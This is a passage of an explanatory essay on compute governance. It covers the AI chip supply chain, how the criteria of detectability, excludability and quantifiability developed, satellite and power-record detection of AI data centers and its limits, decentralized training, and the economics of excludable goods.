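# Detectability, Excludability and Quantifiability as Criteria for Where to Govern AI

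## The AI supply chain and the origin of the criteria

Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Compute means both the calculations that train and run AI systems and the hardware that performs them. Several governments already practise some form of compute governance. The United States and the European Union subsidise domestic chip production. In October 2022 the United States also barred firms from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, using export controls, which are rules on what firms may sell abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department runs these controls for chips.

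An authority that wants to govern AI has limited staff, money and legal reach, while making an AI system involves many firms in several countries, so the authority has to choose where to intervene. Research on compute governance favors points where the authority can observe activity (detectability), deny access (excludability) and measure amounts (quantifiability). A fourth property is supply chain concentration, which means that few firms supply a necessary step. A chokepoint is a point that an activity must pass through and that a few actors control.

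Most regulation applies downstream, to how people use a finished product. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), whose *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gave the criteria their present form, expect similar rules for AI but doubt that they will be enough against the worst harms. A copy of a trained model runs on fairly little hardware, so nobody can reliably find every copy, and thieves can run a stolen one out of any regulator's reach. Some harms also spread far from the machine that produced them. A design for a new pathogen, for example, can be shared as easily as any other file. These problems are a reason to act upstream, on what a developer needs to build a model. The argument is weaker for ordinary harms, which courts and fines can deal with afterwards, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues would reserve compute controls for risks that justify prevention beforehand.

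### From lithography machine to trained model

For practical purposes, the chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Makers of the most advanced chips rely on machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think chipmakers could get similar results with older equipment, but much less efficiently.

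The machines go to fabs, the factories that make chips. A foundry is a fab that makes chips for other firms, and the leading one is TSMC in Taiwan. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's 2020 share of the foundry market for the finer generations of chips (10 nanometers and below) at about 90 percent, and Samsung had the rest. Their market figures date from 2020 to 2023, so they describe the supply chain as it was when the framework was being developed.

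A processor is not yet useful for AI when it leaves the fab. AI calculations move enormous quantities of numbers in and out of memory, so manufacturers package the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that very few firms make. The finished product is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations AI needs. Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing them. It owns no leading-edge fab, which is common among chip designers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that accelerators of this class made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

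Buyers install thousands of accelerators in data centers, where fast networking lets the chips work as one machine. Shortly before the 2024 paper appeared, Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips and their servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts. Some firms, such as Meta, run their own clusters, but most AI developers rent computing power from cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China.

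The most important renters here are the frontier laboratories, which develop the most capable models. Most of them either belong to one of the three big cloud firms, as Google DeepMind does, or have a partnership with one, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. At the end of the supply chain, they produce trained models. A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, often many billions of them. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Engineers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and the speed of a chip in operations per second (FLOP/s). The total number of operations used to train a model is its training compute. Running a finished model is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the work of a training run, but people ask for so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI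 compute.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the supply chain as a network of specialised industries rather than a line. It cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps in making semiconductors and up to 500 specialised chemicals for some circuits. Silicon wafers come mainly from Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, light-sensitive coatings from a handful of Japanese firms, and pure gases from about three industrial suppliers. A shortage of any one of these inputs can stop production far downstream. The same source warns against asking which company in the chain is "largest", because companies can be important in different ways, through revenue, factory capacity, technical skill or control over an input that nobody can replace. For an authority looking for leverage, control over an irreplaceable input matters most,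 and a small firm may have more of it than a famous one.

### The four inputs

Policy writing on AI usually divides the ingredients of a model by type of input. Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* named three: data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data is the raw material. Algorithms are the coded procedures that determine what the computer does with the data, including the model's design and training method. Compute carries out those procedures. Sastry and colleagues add talent, meaning the people who write the algorithms, gather the data and keep the training run going. They label it a secondary input because it works through the other three.

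Everything in the previous section up to the cloud provider goes into supplying just one of these inputs, compute. Compute gets so much attention because developers' use of it has grown so fast. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 onward, and rose by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that growth, since the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. The rest came from spending more on larger clusters. Developers spend more because a model's performance on its training objective improves smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size grow together, a pattern known as scaling laws. The other inputs also matter. The researchers who developed the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as others already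 had.

### How the criteria took shape

The idea that hardware might be the easiest part of AI to govern predates the terms detectability, excludability and quantifiability. Hwang (2018) raised it briefly at the end of *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a long study of chips and their markets. He wrote that hardware and its production are more centralized, easier to monitor and less able to evade governance than the software and data that machine learning relies on. His comparison explicitly covers concentration and detectability and at least implies excludability, but it leaves out quantifiability. Hwang also warned that new methods might let machines learn from far fewer examples and so need less compute, and that a country worried about its access to chips would have every reason to fund such methods.

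Three years later, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a list of projects for would-be researchers, called compute "a very promising node" for AI governance. In the entry on compute, Anderljung gave two reasons: compute is easier to detect than talent, ideas or data because it needs energy and physical space, and its supply chain is very concentrated. He added that the usefulness of compute depends crucially on how easily someone can monitor how much of it each actor has and what they use it for, and on how easily someone can restrict its use. He left both questions open, and they correspond to the later criteria of quantifiability and excludability.

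*Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021), a series of forum posts from a trial research project, built on that list. Heim named three features that might make compute more governable: its floor space, its use of energy and cooling water, and its concentrated supply chain. He then added a criterion the list lacked, compute's "unique quantifiability" compared with data and algorithmic innovation. He described the work as somewhere between exploratory and his best guess. His case was also partly political, because he found that researchers agreed more about what to do with compute, namely keep it from less cautious actors, than about goals elsewhere in AI governance.

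Over the next two years Heim, by then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took the argument to a wider audience in talks and interviews. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, he explained that access to chips can be denied because a chip is a physical object that two people cannot use for different work at the same moment, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. He also discussed particular parts of the supply chain as well as compute as a whole. He called the cloud "another choke point" and thought it better than the chip in some respects, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government has a much harder time denying the use of a chip that has already left the country. He acknowledged the drawback that cloud businesses depend on a promise not to look at customers' work, and that providers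 can see only roughly how many chips ran for how many hours.

The set of properties was still changing. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list*, whose last main update was in November 2023, lists quantifiability, rivalrousness and excludability, plus the concentrated supply chain. In economics, a good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Detectability does not appear in Heim's passage, though it had been Anderljung's leading reason.

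In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues settled on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration. They listed detectability first again, made rivalry part of excludability, and treated concentration as a property that strengthens the other three. They said governments can use these properties to see who is developing and running AI (visibility), steer resources toward some projects and away from others (allocation), and respond to broken rules (enforcement). A month later, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) restated the four properties almost unchanged for legal and policy readers.

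The wording is still not fully settled. *What makes compute an important resource to govern for AI development?*, a question-and-answer page from the textbook AI Safety Book, lists compute as "physical, excludable, and quantifiable". Compute is easy to find and withhold because it is physical, but physicality is a poor test by itself, since a smuggled chip is as physical as a registered one.

An appendix to the 2024 paper makes the case by analogy with uranium. Miners and processors turn ore into yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel of lower or higher grade. Similarly, chipmakers turn materials into chips, which developers use to train models of lesser or greater capability. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor, and states have limited nuclear proliferation for decades partly through careful accounting, with serial numbers, export controls and international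 inspections. Compute may have an advantage, because some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59. The appendix also describes the analogy's limits. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. Chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect at a border. Enriched uranium has a narrow range of uses, while a capable model has a very wide one. The nuclear regime developed piecemeal in response to crises, and it did not stop North Korea from building weapons. The difference that matters most for the criteria is that a moderately skilled person can download published model weights and skip the training that compute controls are meant to govern, whereas knowing how a bomb works has seldom been enough to build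 one.

### The 2024 comparison of inputs

The claim that compute is the most governable input rests on a comparison by Sastry and colleagues, who use a grid to rate the four inputs and the one output, the trained model.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
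| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is the only column with the same grade in every row, but the grades are the authors' judgments. The part of the paper that presents them does not define "high" or "medium", explain how the group arrived at a rating, or report whether anyone dissented. The paper has nineteen authors and states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Several worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls suspicion of bias toward AI developers "healthy".

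Some of the ratings are clearly argued. Algorithms rate low on excludability because ideas leak, and the paper's example is the United States government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Talent rates low on quantifiability because the available measures, such as citation counts, vary by field and favor older researchers. Other ratings are harder to account for. The text describes both data and algorithms as difficult to control after publication, yet data is rated a grade higher on excludability. Trained models are rated medium on excludability, which looks like an average of two very different cases, models kept on a company's servers and models whose weights anyone can download.

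Concentration alone also does little to make trained models governable. They rate high on concentration, presumably because only some tens of organizations work at the frontier, but low on detectability and quantifiability. A regulator could list the makers of such models and still not know where the copies are.

The table compares inputs rather than links of the supply chain, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone choosing where to intervene. The evidence in the compute column comes from several links. Compute is detectable because data centers are huge and use a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip, often a cloud provider, can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable because chips have countable units and published specifications, and it is concentrated chiefly because of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. Compute can therefore score high on all four properties even if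 no single link does. Sastry and colleagues break concentration down by link, giving market shares for each, but they do not do the same for the other three properties.

One workable scale rates a link high on detectability or quantifiability if the authority can detect or measure it without the governed party's help, medium if a third party has to help, and low if the authority must rely entirely on the governed party's own account. Excludability is high if a denial of access holds, medium if it leaks or people can partly replace what they lost, and low if nobody can take the access back. On this scale, the trained model's medium rating for excludability combines two different cases, because a laboratory can withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers but nobody can withdraw weights that are already public.

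## Whether activity can be observed: detectability

An AI facility may be called detectable because an authority can learn that it exists, where it is, who owns it, or what its chips are computing. A regulator enforcing a rule on large training runs needs to know all four, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

Even at an easily detected site such as Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, outsiders can't be sure who uses the computers or for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research institute's online catalog of AI data centers, gives the site's position, names Google as the owner, and estimates its computing power at 199,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing rate of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The estimates come from satellite images, regulatory filings and data on chips, none of which could show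 what the machines are working on.

The owner and user often differ because most developers rent. The rental terms for any one building are often secret, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the catalog. Conversely, analysts have traced more than three quarters of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them, often without learning which buildings hold the chips.

Signs of activity such as heat can show that a site is running without showing what it is used for. In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells thermal images taken from space, published an image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, and advertised it as revealing "true operational activity" (SatVu, 2025). The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and bitcoin mines give off heat, as AI training clusters do.

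Owners' announcements are a weak substitute for observation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that commercial announcements did not match satellite pictures of two sites, Khazna's data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. It concluded that nobody should rely only on official timelines, permits and company publications. Satellite pictures can correct false claims about what a company has built, but not about what it is computing.

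### The argument from size, power and cooling

Sastry and colleagues rate compute as highly detectable because large clusters are physically bulky. Their example is the Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts. A cluster like this fills an industrial building, sometimes the size of several football fields. Construction can cost billions of dollars, and the builder has to apply for permits and a share of the local power supply, which creates records. Sastry and colleagues also cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023, few enough for a small office to check one by one.

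They attach caveats. A builder could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant. Underground data centers already exist, although nobody had yet shown an AI supercomputer in one. A second caveat matters more for the four senses. Finding a data center does not identify the models inside it. For that, the owner would have to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems, and would have to separate AI from the other work that most data centers also do. (How well a provider can tell the two apart is a question about cloud providers.)

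The argument therefore supports rating the existence and location of large sites as highly detectable, since satellites can observe them without anyone's permission. Identifying the owner usually requires permits and company records, and so a third party's help. To learn what computing takes place, the authority depends on the provider or on the developer's own account.

A US executive order of October 2023 required any company with a very large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The order was a sensible way to fill the gaps, but it worked only for owners who told the truth, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

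Epoch AI's catalog is the best public test of how well outsiders can detect AI data centers from their physical size. Its researchers start from news stories, company announcements, social media and databases, then look for the site in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment (rectangular units with fans, on the roof or around the building), rows of backup diesel generators and, almost always, a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

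Permits then provide more detail. A data center's diesel generators pollute, so it normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often names the owner and lists the generators. Using permits this way works well in the United States, where many local governments post these documents online, and less well elsewhere.

Early versions of the catalog covered about 15 percent of the world's AI chips. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45 percent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The two figures may not count the same thing, but the size of the increase suggests that coverage had been limited mainly by effort. The researchers put large sites first, concentrate on the United States, and mostly leave out facilities that opened before 2024. Much of the missing capacity is therefore in places where nobody has looked hard, so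 neither figure measures how often a search succeeds. Governments can also search harder than a research institute. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media, for its article *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that insiders have proprietary data that most people lack.

Some of the gaps do come from limited visibility. Epoch AI's researchers expect to miss obscure sites, and they think the many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. Cooling equipment is the main signal of a large site, but Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

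### How small a site can be before it disappears

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory consider an international agreement that limits AI development. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be monitored. This requires that monitored sites follow the rules, that all newly made chips go to monitored sites, and that inspectors find existing undeclared chips. For each requirement, they look for the facility size at which the available methods stop working.

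The first two tasks remain fairly feasible as the size limit falls. Inspectors watch monitored chips one by one, so a lower limit makes the work more expensive but not impossible, and only a few factories make new chips. A hidden chip factory would also be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centers it supplied. The search for undeclared chips fails first. But if the second task succeeds, inspectors need that search only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards.

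The central estimate is that most facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, can be found if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the chances of finding a facility drop sharply.

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. The cooling method depends on how much heat there is.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power draw | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
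|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual beside a small building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or on a pad | Common on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | Similar units serve 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

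Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual, so analysts can look for it. A site a tenth of that size would be harder to spot this way because it would use the kind of cooling equipment supermarkets use.

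The main evidence for the 10-megawatt line is a single experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are very few. A program that could find half of all small data centers would miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. The perfect detection rate above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the sample included. If there were twenty, a program that misses one large site in ten would have about a 12 percent chance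 of finding them all. They acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not that it is impossible below it.

Another problem is that satellites detect heat, which depends on power use, while rules on AI usually concern computing power, and the ratio between the two is changing. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts today and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At today's ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 12 megawatts. At the projected ratio they need about 4.4, which is below the range where cooling towers are economical. As chips improve, more computing power will fit below the satellites' detection threshold, even if nobody tries to hide it.

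Power records can reveal the high, flat load that a data center draws day and night. A utility would certainly notice a 10-megawatt customer, but it would not know from the load what the customer was doing. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also run around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, a data center's load looks like that of a cold-storage warehouse. Power monitoring also needs the utility's cooperation, which a foreign inspector may not get.

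Koopmanschap and Barten discuss the remaining methods more briefly. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they show only its outside, and a state can close its airspace to them. Intercepting network traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors for vibration and noise can help with underground sites, but someone has to place them close by, so they are useful only once a site is suspected. Human sources matter for facilities of every size, although small ones employ fewer people who might talk.

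All of this assumes that the operator is not hiding. One who is can generate power off the grid, so that it doesn't appear in the utility's records, and can disconnect the training network from the internet. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents under active concealment, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their only upper limit comes from counting chips by owner, which leaves something like a million chips unaccounted for. They stress how uncertain this part is, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

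Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, three of which would license or monitor hardware above a stated size. Scher and colleagues would begin at 16 H100s, Miotti and colleagues at 10^17 FLOP/s, and Aguirre at 10^18 FLOP/s. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI uses for its conversions, so the last two limits are about 50 and 500 H100s. All three limits are at least 20 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites reliably find. A treaty with such limits would have to rely on declarations, chip tracking and informants for information about small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that most existing chips would enter monitoring through declarations, with detection used to catch the rest.

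### Several methods at once, and false alarms

No single method has to be sufficient on its own. The two examples below use invented numbers to show the possible benefits and drawbacks of combining methods.

*Illustration 1.* Suppose satellites have a 50 percent chance of finding a given hidden site, power records a 40 percent chance, and informants a 30 percent chance. If the three methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent. The chance that at least one finds the site is therefore 79 percent, compared with 50 percent for satellites alone.

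The combined chance depends heavily on the three methods being independent. In the worst case, the other two methods find only sites that the satellites would have found anyway, and the combined chance is 50 percent. In a more realistic middle case, half the hidden sites are badly hidden, and the three methods find them 80, 70 and 50 percent of the time. The other half are well hidden, and the chances are 20, 10 and 10 percent. Each method's average is the same as before. Together they find 66 percent of all the sites, but only 35 percent of the well-hidden ones, which are probably the ones an inspector cares about most.

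Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is reasonable for accidental failures but less so when an operator is trying to hide. Installing chips in a working aluminum smelter, for example, both conceals the cooling equipment and explains the electricity bill. Every method also works less well on small facilities.

*Illustration 2: false alarms.* Suppose a country has 1,000 candidate sites, 5 of which are hidden AI data centers. A test flags 90 percent of the hidden data centers and 2 percent of the ordinary sites. On average, it will flag 4.5 hidden data centers and 19.9 of the 995 ordinary sites, about 24 in all. Fewer than one in five of the flagged sites will be hidden data centers, even though the test seems very accurate.

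An inspectorate could easily visit 24 sites, but smaller facilities are harder to check because there are so many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The same test on 20,000 sites would produce about 400 false alarms, not counting those from the millions of other commercial buildings with similar loads. A second, independent test on the flagged sites would remove nearly all the false alarms but would also miss another tenth of the real ones.

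The 2 percent has to be a guess for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and found no published measurement of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training. Climate models, molecular simulations and financial models can all produce similar loads. Ansari thinks researchers should establish the error rate before any regulator bases a decision on power data. That seems right, since a rate of 10 percent would give a very different result in the illustration.

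### Training spread over many sites

Everything so far assumes that a developer who wants to train a powerful model has to gather the chips in one place. A large model does not fit in the memory of one accelerator, so engineers divide it among many, which must work in lockstep. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the internet, describes how, at each step, every copy of the model usually works on different data, exchanges the resulting corrections (called gradients) with the others, and applies the same update. These exchanges are so large that the links between the chips can slow training more than the chips themselves do. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, by the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits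 per second.

Engineers have found ways to train AI models without synchronizing the chips so tightly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems this raises, distinguishes between large companies that use these methods to link several of their own data centers and volunteers who use them to pool chips over the internet with no one in control.

Several teams, including Google's Gemini team, have already trained frontier models on chips in more than one data center. Splitting training this way makes it easier to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes building smaller data centers near existing power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare, and running them as one cluster. Sites of that size are still far above 10 megawatts, so a satellite would find them as easily as before.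 But satellite images would not show whether two data centers in different states were training one model or two. A rule that applies to training runs of a certain size would then depend on the company's own account of which sites took part.

Training over the internet is the more serious objection, because the sites can be small enough to escape every method in the previous sections. The leading technique, DiLoCo, lets each site train alone for many steps and then share only the accumulated change. In its developers' tests, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Other researchers compress what the sites send by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest ones. The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as using a third less computing, and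 Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one central cluster for the same result.

By December 2025, the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. One of them, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion weights, and its participants worked for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

The biggest result since then came in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), using ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators could join, and each round had an average of 17 contributing participants and a maximum of 20. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates compressed more than 146-fold. Each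 exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy almost 95 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for INTELLECT-1.

The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center and released in 2023, and it was trained on about half as many tokens. It scored 67.1 percent to Llama's 65.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6 to Llama's 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, since the training data and recipes differ. Llama 2 is also an old model to compare against. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, around a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The run is convincing evidence that slow links no longer rule out training at this size, but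 nobody has shown the same for a frontier model.

It is also an unusual test of detectability, because this run was about as public as a training run can be. The participants coordinated through a blockchain that anyone can read, and a validating program checked that each participant was training on its assigned data. An outsider could therefore learn both that the run existed and what it was computing, whereas the computation in an ordinary data center is much harder to detect than the data center itself. It was harder to find out where the chips were and who owned them. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants by their registration numbers on the blockchain, but they note that such a number can change owners. Satellite images would not have helped, because eight accelerators fit in a single server.

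Someone training in secret could not advertise for volunteers like this and would have to own or control the sites, which would be hard at the scale needed. Epoch AI estimates the effective speed of a frontier data center in late 2025 at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. On the same assumptions, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would deliver about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so a secret project would need about 500 such sites to match the data center, and perhaps 1,500 after losses from loose synchronization. Equipping 1,500 sites would take more chips than Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for worldwide.

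Spreading out across many sites also gives an inspector more chances. If each of 500 sites had a 1 percent chance of being found, independent of the others, the chance that all of them would escape is less than 1 percent. An inspector who found one would see only a small, ordinary-looking data center and would need a way to recognize what it was part of. But hundreds of sites also have hundreds of landlords, electricians and technicians, any of whom could talk.

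Researchers disagree about how long training over the internet will lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the computing used in internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years, but internet projects would need many more chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, it would supply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation and more than the EU's threshold. A network with about $30 billion of hardware, as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth, could reach the frontier of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but that such projects are unlikely to gather enough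 chips for it this decade. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil called frontier training over a network of ordinary computers almost impossible, though he thought it might be possible across several small data centers.

Ansari takes the threat more seriously. He cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling the world's computers in general, and calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature. Ansari thinks frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

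These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern when decentralized training will catch up with the frontier. A regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability needs to know instead how much computing that ability takes, and better algorithms lower the amount every year. Decentralized projects could reach that amount while still far behind the leading laboratories. The newest training methods may help them, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores, splits across slow links more easily than ordinary training does. One project has already used it to improve an existing model with the output of more than 800 separate machines. Epoch AI accepts that decentralized projects limit the scale of models that regulation can reach, as long as enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers.

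## Whether access can be denied: excludability

Excludability is an authority's power to stop people from using a resource, such as a data center. An authority may lack this power even over a data center it has found. The term comes from economics, where it describes an owner's power to keep others from using a good. Much of the difficulty in applying it to AI governance arises because the authority is usually not the owner.

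### Rival and excludable goods

A good is excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay, and rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper on public goods defined only rivalry, though economists usually trace both ideas to it. Samuelson described collective goods as those where each person's consumption leads to "no subtraction" from anyone else's. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits excludability to the economist Richard Musgrave, who argued in 1941 that people will pay as little as they can toward a public service if they know that nobody can exclude them from it. Musgrave combined the two criteria in one definition in 1969, and in 1973 he and Peggy Musgrave drew the four-box table that textbooks still print. Three of the boxes have clear examples in AI.

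| | Owner can exclude others | Owner cannot exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | An accelerator in a locked data center | A space in a shopping center's parking lot |
| Nonrival | Model weights on the developer's own servers | A published algorithm |

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of a parking space that would cost too much to guard relative to its worth. A chip is rival because it performs a limited number of operations per second, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm without slowing each other down. Once an algorithm's inventors publish it, they also can't stop anyone from using it.

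For Romer, rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the legal system. The owner of a computer program, for example, can exclude people through encryption or a law against copying. A chip is therefore equally rival everywhere, but its excludability can change when it crosses a border. Skilled people are rival too, since a researcher cannot be in two places at once, but Sastry and colleagues think privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a government may control who employs them.

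Rivalry also determines how much damage a leak does. If a control on 100,000 chips fails for 1,000 of them, the evaders get 1 percent of the computing power. If a control on a model's weights fails for a single copy, everyone can soon have the whole model, because weights, unlike chips, can be copied.

### From the possessor to the regulator

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is excludable, meaning that it can be withheld from particular people or for particular uses. They reason that anyone who wants to run a computation on an AI chip must either possess the chip or, more commonly, rent time on it from a cloud provider that does. Whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, because users' instructions reach the chip over a network that the possessor controls and, as a last resort, the possessor can unplug it.

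Hackers are an exception to the first premise, because they use chips that they neither own nor rent. Sastry and colleagues reply that an operator can notice intruders by monitoring energy and computing use, and can then easily expel them. Chatbot customers are a larger exception, because they also neither own nor rent the chips but get much of what the chips can produce. The premise is true of people who want to run their own computations, which covers training a model but not using one.

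The second premise is hard to dispute, but under it the power to exclude belongs to the possessor. The conclusion that compute "can be allocated or withheld" does not specify who would withhold it. Romer's definition is limited in the same way, since he calls a good excludable if its *owner* can prevent others from using it. A regulator has that power only if the law applies to the possessor and the possessor obeys.

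A cloud provider in the regulator's own country usually meets both conditions. Sastry and colleagues describe regulators deciding who may have access and providers carrying out the decision, much as internet companies already shut down illegal online drug markets. The two jobs are separated because a provider deciding alone has a profit incentive to let in too many customers. If the same chips belong to a company abroad whose government objects to the rule, the company can still exclude anyone it likes, but the regulator can't. If the actor the regulator wants to stop holds the chips itself, it can also keep inspectors away from them.

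### New sales, existing stocks and capabilities

An export control denies access by blocking sales of chips to buyers without a license. Withdrawing access after a chip has been delivered is much harder, because it takes the buyer's cooperation or a seizure. A control on sales therefore limits the supply of new chips but doesn't affect the chips buyers already have.

*Illustration 3.* Suppose a country has 500,000 accelerators, and each year it buys 200,000 more and scraps a tenth of its stock. Then a ban on sales begins, and nobody evades it.

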